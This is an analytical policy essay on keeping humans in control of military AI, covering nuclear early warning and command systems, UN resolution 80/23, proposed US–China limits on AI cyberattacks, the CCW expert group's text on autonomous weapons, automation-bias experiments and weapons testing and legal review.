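The critical-actions wording covers a report that missiles are on their way, since few things are more critical to informing the decision. A person would have to be involved before the report reached the leader, but the wording does not specify how much that person must do. An officer who telephones the radar stations is involved, and so, arguably, is one who only forwards the report. Each state also judges for itself which actions are critical. A state could exclude software that discards some radar signals as noise because it seems routine, even though it affects the information everyone later in the process receives.

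The wording that covers all of NC3 avoids arguments about what is critical, because it includes every system, down to the routing of messages. However, it requires human control and oversight of systems, whereas the 2022 paper requires human involvement in actions. A general who can switch off the warning software arguably controls the system, even if nobody checks a particular warning. The broadest of the three wordings could therefore let through the false alarm that the 2022 paper would stop. A drafter could close both gaps by putting all of NC3 under human oversight and also requiring a human to check every attack warning.

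An agreement that covers more than the launch decision is harder to reach, because early warning is one of the uses the major powers want for AI. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the Indian think tank ORF, reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network of how American, Chinese and Russian sources discuss the technology. In the American sources, the aims are better warning and attack assessment. The Chinese sources focus on better strategic early warning, and the Russian ones on faster detection of threats and predictions of damage. Some Russian sources also discuss using AI to plan retaliation. The comparison covers what people in these countries write, which may be far from what their armed forces have installed. But it helps to explain why China and the United States could agree to keep the launch decision with humans while both showed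 signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, as Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute observed in February 2026.

### A human with nothing but the machine's warning

The main objection to the pledge is that the human making the decision may know too little to question a computer's advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. There is a human in the loop because the leader decides, but the leader has no other information, and people tend to defer to a computer's conclusions even when they have reason to doubt them.

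Human approval may add little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 100,000, and that the warning system detects every real attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days it will report about one real attack and 100 false ones, so about 1 per cent of its alarms will be real. If an officer checks an alarm by looking at the same screen, the chance that it is real stays at 1 per cent. If the officer consults a separate source that is just as reliable and makes unrelated mistakes, and that source also reports an attack, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. In a serious crisis, when the prior chance of an attack might be 1 in 100, a single alarm raises the chance to about 91 per cent. A leader would then have good reason to believe the alarm, although about one such alarm in eleven would still be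 false.

Leaders have depended on machines for decades, but AI could make that dependence riskier. Nobody can see a launch on another continent without a satellite or radar, and the 1979 alarm did not involve AI. An engineer can, at least in principle, trace how a conventional program got from its input to its output, whereas the rules of an advanced machine-learning system lie in a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot interpret. An officer who doubts such a system's alarm may therefore find no reasoning to examine.

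A better reply is that AI could make the warnings more accurate. ORF expects it could reduce false alarms, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* suggests it could resolve conflicting signals faster. If better software cut false alarms in the example to one day in 10,000, the chance that a single peacetime alarm was real would rise from 1 to 9 per cent. A complete ban on AI in early warning could therefore do harm. But it is hard to know whether the software is better. Operators can count its false alarms on quiet days, but they can learn little from those days about how it would behave in a crisis, and they have no record of a nuclear missile attack to test it on.

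Others would start by reducing the pressure to launch quickly. A false warning is most dangerous for a state that plans to launch before incoming warheads land because its own missiles might not survive them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that a state without vulnerable missiles in silos would have less reason to launch on warning. Since 1998, India has sponsored a resolution that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert. The General Assembly adopted it by 117 votes to 50 in 2025, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record of the votes by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. More time would help a leader whether or not the warning came from AI. But states that rely on early launch would have to change their war plans, which is a much bigger request than a pledge about software.

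The objection shows that the existing pledges are incomplete, but they do rule out automatic retaliation. To protect against the false alarm as well, a commitment would have to specify what the human must know. It could require a designated officer to check every AI-generated attack warning against a source that doesn't use the same data, and to confirm it before anyone presents it to the leader as grounds for nuclear use. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* prefers general phrases such as "meaningful human control", which at least direct attention to the human's role. But Russia could not reject a specific procedure for resting on an undefined adjective. The procedure would, however, take minutes that governments with vulnerable missiles may think they can't spare.

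### What resolution 80/23 asks for

Mexico tried to cover all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in one text. After consultations that began in July 2025, it submitted a draft to the First Committee. On 1 December, the UN General Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which has four operative paragraphs.

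1. The Assembly "demands", without legal force, that humans maintain control and oversight over NC3 systems, including those with AI, until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies and doctrines that affirm this control and put it into practice. Their systems should "not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to inform relevant forums about their measures, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.
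3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states should develop in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings.
4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026.

The second paragraph would change the most. A state that published its doctrine would have to explain who checks a warning and how, and other governments could compare that explanation with what they know of the state's forces. In presenting the draft, Mexico stressed that it required no budget and no new mechanism or process.

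The United Nations record confirms the reported vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the text or abstained. China must therefore have abstained, as must India and Pakistan if "nuclear-weapon state" includes states outside the NPT.

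The Assembly also voted separately on two paragraphs. The first, in the preamble, warns that malfunctions, biases and hallucinations in AI systems could lead to accidental nuclear use. It passed by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions. The second, which puts the subject on the 2026 agenda, passed by 104 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Fewer states took part in these votes, so the lower support means little.

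### Why nuclear-armed states did not support it

Russia gave its reasons before the committee vote (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). Its delegate argued that the nuclear uses of AI belong in a wider discussion of strategic stability, mainly among the states that have nuclear weapons. He also called the draft premature because governments share no definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be open to different interpretations. The point about definitions is sound, and it applies equally to Russia's own pledge. But it is an odd reason to vote against the draft, because the third paragraph calls for common understandings. Russia's preference for talks among nuclear powers seems a more likely motive.

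France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave a joint explanation of their votes. Reaching Critical Will lists it but doesn't give its content, so this account of their motives is partly inference. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI, which France and Britain neither opposed nor abstained on. They evidently accept that the United Nations may discuss military AI, so their objection must be to the nuclear text. That text goes beyond the three countries' 2022 promise by covering all of NC3, calls for published doctrines, and ties human control to the elimination of nuclear weapons. The three also requested votes on several other disarmament texts that session, including one on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. According to ORF, the major nuclear powers wanted to avoid future commitments that could constrain them.

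The United States also has a broader objection. It voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, which it said could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, considers the US vote on the nuclear text consistent with this view. In October 2026 American diplomats told the First Committee that the United Nations was not the right place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Better drafting could address some of the French and British concerns, but not the American objection to using the United Nations as the forum.

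India and Pakistan may have had an additional reason. Both are outside the NPT and object to texts that rest on it, and the second paragraph of resolution 80/23 addresses "nuclear-weapon States", a term the treaty limits to five other countries. Neither India nor Pakistan raised this about the AI text in its speech before the vote. In October 2026, India's delegate repeated to the First Committee the principle that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions".

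Australia, which voted in favour, wanted the text to give more weight to what AI could do for nuclear safety and encouraged Mexico to keep talking to the nuclear-weapon states. A future sponsor could use both suggestions. It could also propose the second paragraph by itself, without the references to disarmament. That might win over France and Britain, but it would probably lose some of the 118 votes. Mexico insisted when it presented the draft that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee safety, and many of its supporters would dislike a text that appeared to accept the weapons as long as humans controlled them.

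It is not clear whether the 2026 session adopted a successor. An agenda item allows states to submit a text but does not require them to. On 3 November 2026, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said his country's initiative aimed to keep AI from deciding on the use of any weapon of mass destruction, which would include chemical and biological weapons. La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026) mentions no new draft or vote. Anyone planning to propose a text should first check the Assembly's records under that agenda item.

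### A red line around nuclear command systems

All these promises concern what a state does with its own nuclear weapons. A crisis could also begin if one state's software interfered with another's nuclear command system. The second state might have only minutes to decide whether the interference was an accident or the start of a war. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in September 2026, described separate proposals on this problem by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both take part in a US–China dialogue on AI that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

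Sisson would let only humans authorize AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would prohibit AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would also add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He wants the two governments to negotiate a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that they could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Russia, by contrast, gave the lack of a definition as a reason to wait.

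This looks like the most promising next step available. Either government would give up little by agreeing to it, and it would benefit even a state whose rival ignored it, since no government wants its own software to start a nuclear crisis by mistake. It would require more than the launch pledge does, because someone in each cyber command would need the exclusive authority to approve these attacks, and the software would need limits it may not have today. The rule might also make an attack harder to excuse. Today a government can blame a malfunctioning AI, but under the red line it would be admitting a breach by doing so.

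The hardest word to define is "start". An officer might approve a cyber operation against an army's communications, and the software might then enter a server that also carries nuclear orders. In that case, a human started the operation, but the AI chose the server. Jiang describes a related problem with defensive software, which may respond automatically to an intrusion in a way that the other side takes for an attack. A rule that requires approval only for an operation as a whole will miss both cases.

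A rule on cyberattacks would also not cover other ways to disable a command system. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes an AI with the authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, their owner could see the attack as a strategic threat. Sisson's proposal concerns cyberattacks, so it would not prevent an AI from jamming or ramming a satellite. Jiang's proposal could prevent this, depending on what "attacking" means.

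The same article considers any agreement to limit military AI "fundamentally unverifiable", partly because a determined state could disguise its code. That is a strong reason not to ban software that helps a state find a rival's submarines, because such software could give a cheater a decisive advantage. It matters less here, because a state that secretly let its AI start these attacks would gain some speed but risk an unwanted nuclear crisis. The red line is easy to keep because breaking it gains a state so little, but this also limits its value. It would prevent accidents but not deliberate attacks, which can be just as destabilising.

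Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Trump has warned that broad restraints could help China, and Beijing suspects that talk of AI safety may become a pretext for technological barriers. Negotiations also face a practical obstacle. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, but in Washington the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for it, so a Chinese negotiator may not know which agency's agreement counts.

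A workable text could apply to any kind of attack and require a designated senior official to approve each target inside the other side's nuclear command network. If the software could not determine whether a target belonged to that network, it would have to stop and request human input. Each side would rely on its own intelligence about the other's network, so mistakes would still be possible, but neither would have to hand over a list of its most sensitive systems.

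## Requiring human judgement over lethal force

A commitment to human judgement over lethal force would affect armed forces far more than the nuclear pledges do, because officers at war constantly decide whether to use conventional weapons, while leaders may never have to decide whether to use nuclear ones. States have nevertheless agreed on the wording. In September 2026 the GGE adopted by consensus a text that requires "control and human judgment" over lethal autonomous weapons. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, dates the decision to 4 September, although he had stopped the clock and it was already early on 5 September.

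### Why states accept the phrase

A week later the parties to the CCW met to prepare their review conference. The speeches, in the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, help to explain the consensus. Russia's delegate called human control an important means of ensuring compliance with humanitarian law, then said that states should decide for themselves what form it takes. No government wants to argue in public for weapons that nobody controls, and a government that may define control for itself gives up nothing by promising it. States can therefore agree on human control until somebody proposes a definition.

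States disagree, for example, about what the human has to control. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine transcript, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued at the GGE's final session that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It said the law does not necessarily require control over the weapon itself, of the kind a pilot has over an aircraft. A gunner cannot steer or recall a shell, but can know roughly where it will land and what it will destroy.

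States also disagree about how long control has to last. One amendment would have required people to keep the ability to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon operated. Singapore objected that this seemed to demand constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. It added that air-defence systems face threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for any human to intervene meaningfully. Türkiye joined the consensus after putting on record that the text does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

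States also disagree about whether human control is a new legal duty or a new name for old ones. In 2025 the United States argued that "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the GGE's phrase at the time, was a new term that humanitarian law does not require. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the United States also objected to treating judgement and control as a single standard, because this would leave more room for different interpretations. Pakistan gave a good answer in March 2026, saying that states should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century, regardless of whether the words appear in older law (Varella, 2026, in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

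Russia complains that international law does not define these terms, but it also objects to new restrictions in principle. In September 2026 its delegate said that humanitarian law already applies in full, that he saw no convincing argument for further bans, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. States could agree on the missing definition, but Russia's wish to leave the forms of control to each state rules that out. Some autonomous weapons may turn out to reduce harm. That would be a reason to permit those weapons under conditions, but somebody would still have to decide where to send them.

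### The rival wordings

The best-known national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". American officials have told the GGE that the word is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human judgement differs between weapons and situations. The directive does not require a human to approve each target, so an officer may exercise all of the judgement when deciding to release the weapon.

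The directive's procedures are firmer than this phrase. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further instructions. A foreign government could usefully ask about each of these rules. But the directive is an internal order, which the Pentagon can rewrite without anyone else's consent. A negotiator who likes its wording should check which version is in force and copy the words into the agreement, since a reference to the directive would let one party change the meaning later.

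The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, has made it a central demand. In a March 2026 statement to the GGE, the coalition argued that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without meaningful control over it (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Advocates generally want a user who understands the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee its effects, limits where and for how long it operates, and is accountable for the result. The word "meaningful" rules out an officer who presses a button with no idea what will happen, but it does not specify how much the officer has to know or whether he or she must be able to stop the weapon after launch.

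The GGE tried to find its own wording. In December 2025 the chair moved "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the part of the draft that restated existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). This made it look more like a new duty. In March 2026 the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella reports that many delegations rejected this as insufficient to protect civilians. Their concern is understandable, because a good-faith test may excuse an officer who sincerely held a foolish belief.

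In the final week the chair changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel told the meeting that it wanted the change because the old phrase, presented as a single concept, could be read to mean that a human must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Israel thinks that humans can also exercise judgement through the design of the system and the planning of the mission. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that an armed force needs. Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because, as it read the text, humans still exercise the control. The states that accepted the new phrase still disagree about what it means.

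### What the experts adopted

The text that the GGE adopted has no legal force, and its parties have left open whether it ever will. It opens with a description of the weapons, and American diplomats consider this description one of the group's two main advances. A draft from the previous winter, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in these tasks. A weapon would still count if an operator had set the parameters of its targets. According to Acheson, the chair added this clarification because some feared that the word "identify" would narrow the description. Without the clarification, a state could argue that its weapon does not identify targets because a human had specified what to look for.

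A few hours before the adoption, the chair read out how the group understood the final version of this paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone with an optional autonomous mode therefore seems to be covered even if its crew usually flies it by hand. The paragraph appears to exclude attacks on a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation. This exception does not cover a whole class of targets, such as tanks, because the system then decides which tanks to attack.

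The prohibitions mostly repeat existing law. The July draft banned the use of lethal autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The law already forbids commanders to use such weapons. Before the text was adopted, Türkiye stated that it understood the paragraphs with the word "must" to reflect existing obligations and to bind each state only as far as that state has accepted them. The July draft did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC asked for such a ban in August, but the last round of changes weakened the text.

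Delegates argued hard over limits on targets, duration, area and scale. The draft before them in the final week required that users be able to limit the types of targets and the extent of the operation, but it set no maximum area or duration. The ICRC, which considered all the measures a minimum, pointed out that some required only that a user "can" impose a limit, so the user might not always have to do so. Bangladesh feared that words such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional, while Canada said the measures were not cumulative obligations. The draft no longer mentioned the number of engagements, meaning how many attacks a weapon may carry out, and the ICRC wanted that reference restored.

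Delegates removed further provisions in the last hours of the talks. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a human to check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other cuts. The final text no longer mentions ethical considerations or the design and development of weapons, and it covers only humanitarian law, where earlier drafts covered international law in general. It also no longer requires predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. According to the chair, it instead requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

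Panama regretted the removal of some guidance on applying human judgement in practice. France said the experts still have to work out legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's freedom to change its own mission parameters, the technical side of testing, and accountability in practice. The wording changed until the last night, so a drafter should borrow only from the final report, which the UN's disarmament office lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

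The description of the weapons is probably the most reusable part. The United States and Russia have both accepted it, so a new proposal can use it without reopening an argument that took more than ten years. The provisions on human judgement are less useful to copy, because they were accepted partly because of what they leave undecided.

### Banning some weapons and regulating others

Most proposals for new rules have two tiers. The first bans autonomous weapons that seem unacceptable under any conditions. The second allows the others, but with limits on, for example, where and for how long they may operate. France told the other parties in September that the GGE text confirms this division into prohibitions and regulations. The disagreement is over which weapons belong in the first tier.

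The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects and those that target people directly. In its working paper, it says it is difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The weapon would have to tell civilians from fighters and recognise soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons.

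For the second tier, the ICRC would allow attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. Other objects become military targets only through their use, location or purpose, so their status can change while the drone is in the air. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that has carried soldiers but returns to normal service before the weapon strikes.

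Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). In November, Human Rights Watch (2026) and Amnesty International joined its call for a protocol that prohibits some systems and regulates others.

The United States sees no need for new bans. It wants the GGE to spell out how existing law applies and which measures help states to follow it. It also proposes that governments voluntarily tell each other how they implement the law, which would build confidence whether or not its other proposals are adopted. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington and Moscow both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. The main difference is that Russia would write down less,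 leaving the methods of control to each state.

China has supported new rules within the CCW, but the ban it has proposed seems narrow. RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, counts China among the states that backed or were ready to back a new protocol in November. However, China's 2022 working paper to the GGE would ban only "unacceptable" weapons, which are lethal, operate without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed human expectations. If a weapon has to meet all of these conditions, as the paper seems to intend, hardly any army would want one, and the ban would be a shallow agreement.

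India accepted the September text as a balanced foundation and would like states to compare how they apply it at home. But it does not want rules that hold back legitimate research or stigmatise the technology. Its delegate also warned against parallel sets of rules in other forums. The American and Indian ideas for exchanging national practice are close enough that a proposer could combine them without first settling what to ban.

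### One munition, thirty minutes

During the GGE's last week, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, ran workshops in which delegates applied the law to realistic scenarios. Such scenarios are a good test of any wording, because two delegates who like the same phrase may find that they would permit different attacks.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose an army releases one over 20 square kilometres behind the enemy's front for 30 minutes. Nobody approves the target, and jamming prevents anyone from recalling the munition. The commander can set it to look for air-defence radars, for civilian-type lorries that the enemy has requisitioned to carry ammunition, or for people with rifles. The table shows how each wording would probably apply. Only the first row is binding law. The others are a national policy,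 a non-binding text or proposals, so they show what a state could do if it followed them.

| Wording | Air-defence radars | Requisitioned lorries | People with rifles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing humanitarian law | Lawful if the commander expects no excessive civilian harm and takes feasible precautions | Lawful only with good grounds to treat every such lorry in the area as military | Very hard to justify |
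| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (US directive) | Permitted after senior review, within the set time and area | The same, if the attack is lawful | The same, if the attack is lawful |
| "Control and human judgment" (GGE text) | Permitted if people can anticipate and limit the effects | The same, but harder to show | The same, but much harder to show |
| "Meaningful human control" (Stop Killer Robots) | Disputed: depends on whether control must continue after launch | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
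| ICRC proposal | Permitted within limits on area, duration and scale | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The wordings differ little when applied to munitions that attack air-defence radars. Few civilians own anything that resembles such a radar, so a commander can judge in advance what the munition will hit. The main objection would be that meaningful control includes the power to call off the attack.

They differ most on the lorries. Suppose that civilian lorries of the same model pass through the area at random, on average one every two hours. If an average of r lorries pass each hour and the search lasts t hours, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − e^(−rt). This is about 4 per cent for a five-minute search, 22 per cent for 30 minutes and 63 per cent for two hours. If the army doubles the area, and the traffic doubles with it, the chance for a 30-minute search rises to about 39 per cent.

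These invented numbers show why time and area matter, and why a provision without figures settles little. Half an hour over a closed military road may endanger nobody, while five minutes over a market town may be far too long, so one maximum for all places would be a poor rule. A text could instead require the commander to estimate, before release, how many civilian objects the weapon might mistake for a target, and to shorten the search or shrink the area until that number is acceptably low. An officer would have to do more under this rule than under "control and human judgment", and the rule would still work under jamming.

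The exception in the GGE's description could also apply here. If the commander has seen a convoy and sends the munition after it, the convoy may count as a specific group of targets. The munition would then fall outside the description for that attack, even if it has to find the convoy by itself among other traffic. The duties of distinction and precaution would still apply, but the extra measures in the text would not. A drafter who borrows the description should say how closely the munition must be tied to the group the commander saw, for instance by requiring it to abort if it loses track of the convoy.

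The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots have the clearest rule for the rifles, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but armies at war have the strongest reasons to reject it. Infantry are among the most common targets on a modern battlefield, and the ban would apply exactly where jamming makes remote control difficult. It is therefore a demanding commitment in the sense used by Downs and his co-authors, because it would make states give up something they want.

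### What Bessent said about Trump and Xi

In November 2026 the United States and China appeared to extend their understanding on human control beyond nuclear weapons. On 20 November, after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He listed this among the trip's main achievements and said that the two countries' competition over AI would not affect it.

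The understanding did not appear in any written statement, so its content rests on an interview in which Bessent described it in more than one way. In the broader version, humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes. In the narrower version, AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions, but he did not define "major". The broader version would cover even a single drone, while the narrower one might cover only the start of a war.

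Under the narrower version, the army in the example could release its munition at any of the three targets, because one munition is hardly a major operation and a human launched it. Even an attack with a thousand munitions might be allowed, since the officer who ordered it would have been "involved". As Bessent put it, the understanding requires almost nothing of either side. China had already declared in 2025 that all relevant weapons systems are under human control, and the Pentagon's directive has long called for human judgement.

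It also did little for the talks in Geneva, where the CCW's review conference was ending the same week. According to RBC-Ukraine, the American delegation mentioned that the two presidents had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, but still did not support a binding treaty.

Still, the two leaders have now reportedly discussed conventional weapons in these terms, and a proposer could ask both governments to write the understanding down. They could then replace the word "major" with a criterion that officers can recognise. For two nuclear-armed rivals, who is attacked probably matters more than how large the operation is, because a single drone sinking a patrol boat in the South China Sea could start a war. The text might bar either side's autonomous weapons from attacking the other's forces or territory unless a named commander has approved that particular attack. It would need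 an exception for defence against incoming missiles, where Singapore's point about reaction times is hard to answer.

Such a rule would be much narrower than a general duty of human judgement. It would protect few civilians in current wars, since the United States and China are not fighting each other. But each side would have its own reason to follow the rule, at least until a war began, because neither would want its software to fire the first shot.

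### Does human approval work?

Many of these proposals assume that a human who has to approve an attack will prevent some mistakes. Experiments give reasons to doubt this. People tend to defer to computers, which psychologists call automation bias, but they can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was strongest among people with a little knowledge, and it levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty and participants' self-confidence also made a difference.

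If soldiers behave in the same way, a short introductory course could make matters worse by turning sceptics into people who know just enough to trust the machine. The experiment cannot show this directly, because it compared people who already had different amounts of knowledge and may have differed in other ways too. The participants were also members of the public who faced no danger and had no training in the task, whereas military operators work with the same system for months and learn where it fails.

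A later study by Holbrook and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, came closer to the decision at issue. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, identified one of the images from memory as enemy or civilian, and then decided whether to fire a missile. A robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random. When it disagreed with them, most participants reversed their answers, and their accuracy fell considerably. They were students and online volunteers, and the images were hard to remember, so they had reason to doubt themselves, but so does an operator who sees a blurred lorry for a few seconds.

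Human approval has also failed to prevent mistakes in war. On 23 March 2003 a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning from Iraq, killing both of its crew. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, but its human operators made the decision to fire, so a human was in the loop as the usual definition requires. The British board of inquiry found that the operators had about one minute to decide and that the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The Tornado's own identification signal had apparently failed, so the operators lacked the one piece of information that might have contradicted the software. One accident does not show how often human approval fails.

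Human approval can prevent many wrong strikes or few, depending on the operator. Suppose software proposes 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. An operator who checks each one against other information and catches eight mistakes lets two wrong strikes through. A tired operator who catches only one lets nine through. In both cases, the army can truthfully say that a human approved every strike. If the software improves to only one wrong target in 100, operators may pay less attention because they almost never find a mistake.

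Human approval is still useful. In the example, even the tired operator prevents one wrong strike, and somebody with authority has to answer for the others. But a promise of human approval guarantees little unless it also covers the conditions under which people approve strikes. The American wording, "appropriate levels", and the GGE's, "control and human judgment", both leave these conditions to each state.

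As with nuclear warnings, a stronger clause would require that operators have an independent source of information and enough time to examine it. Operators could reject a target without justifying themselves, but would have to give a reason for approving one. Each armed force would also have to slip known false targets into its exercises and record how many its operators reject. An army whose operators approved nearly all the false targets would then know that its human review is a formality, even if no foreign inspector ever saw the figures.

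## Agreeing on testing, legal review and accountability

States can also make commitments about how their armed forces buy, test and operate AI, without banning any weapon. Four political texts do this. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and revised it that November. The REAIM summits produced the other three: the Call to Action of REAIM (2023), REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), known as the Blueprint for Action, and the Pathways to Action of REAIM (2026). All four apply to military AI in general, so they also cover decision-support systems, which the GGE's text on lethal autonomous weapons leaves out.

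### What the duties involve

Suppose an army buys software that searches drone video for enemy artillery and recommends targets to a headquarters.

The army's lawyers would have to decide whether to review it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies to weapons a state buys as well as those it develops. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its armed forces have reviewed new weapons under their own rules since the 1970s.

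A reviewer first establishes what the system does and how the army means to use it. The reviewer then checks whether a treaty bans such a weapon, as one bans blinding lasers, and whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature or causes needless suffering. Most AI products would pass both checks, so the useful part of the review is the conditions it attaches, such as barring a headquarters from using the software in towns or requiring it to compare each recommendation with a second source.

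AI makes legal review harder in two ways. Software that only recommends targets may not count as a "means or method of warfare", so a ministry could decide that it needs no review. An update can also change how the software behaves, so the ministry needs a rule on which changes require a new review. Article 36 does not require states to publish the results, and few states are known to have a standing review procedure.

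The lawyers depend on the engineers' tests, which show only how the software performs in the conditions tested. If the supplier used summer footage of open farmland, the army learns little about how the software would perform in a snow-covered town. The number of trials matters too. If the software errs at a rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 300 trials without a mistake, the army can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 per cent, the army would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

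At about 1,000 targets a day, the pace of the first day of the Iran war, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean ten wrong recommendations a day. The trials also have to be independent, and 300 frames of the same gun on the same afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300. After a major update or a move to a new landscape, at least some of the trials have to be repeated. A promise to "test" software therefore means little unless the army records the software version, the test conditions and the number of trials.

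Training should cover both the officers who approve strikes and the analysts who use the software. Both need to know where their software fails, for example if it mistakes snow-covered farm machinery for howitzers. They won't learn that from a general lecture on AI, and Horowitz and Kahn's experiment suggests that a little general knowledge may make people trust a machine more.

Somebody also has to be responsible, so a written order would name the officer who decides when the headquarters may rely on the software. The system would log each recommendation, what the approving officer saw and how long he or she took. Without a log, investigators of a bad strike can't tell whether the cause was old imagery, the software or a hurried officer, and each person involved can blame the next. Naming only one commander risks holding a major at the front responsible for a defect that procurement officials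 in the capital knew about, so the officials who approved the software should have to sign for it too.

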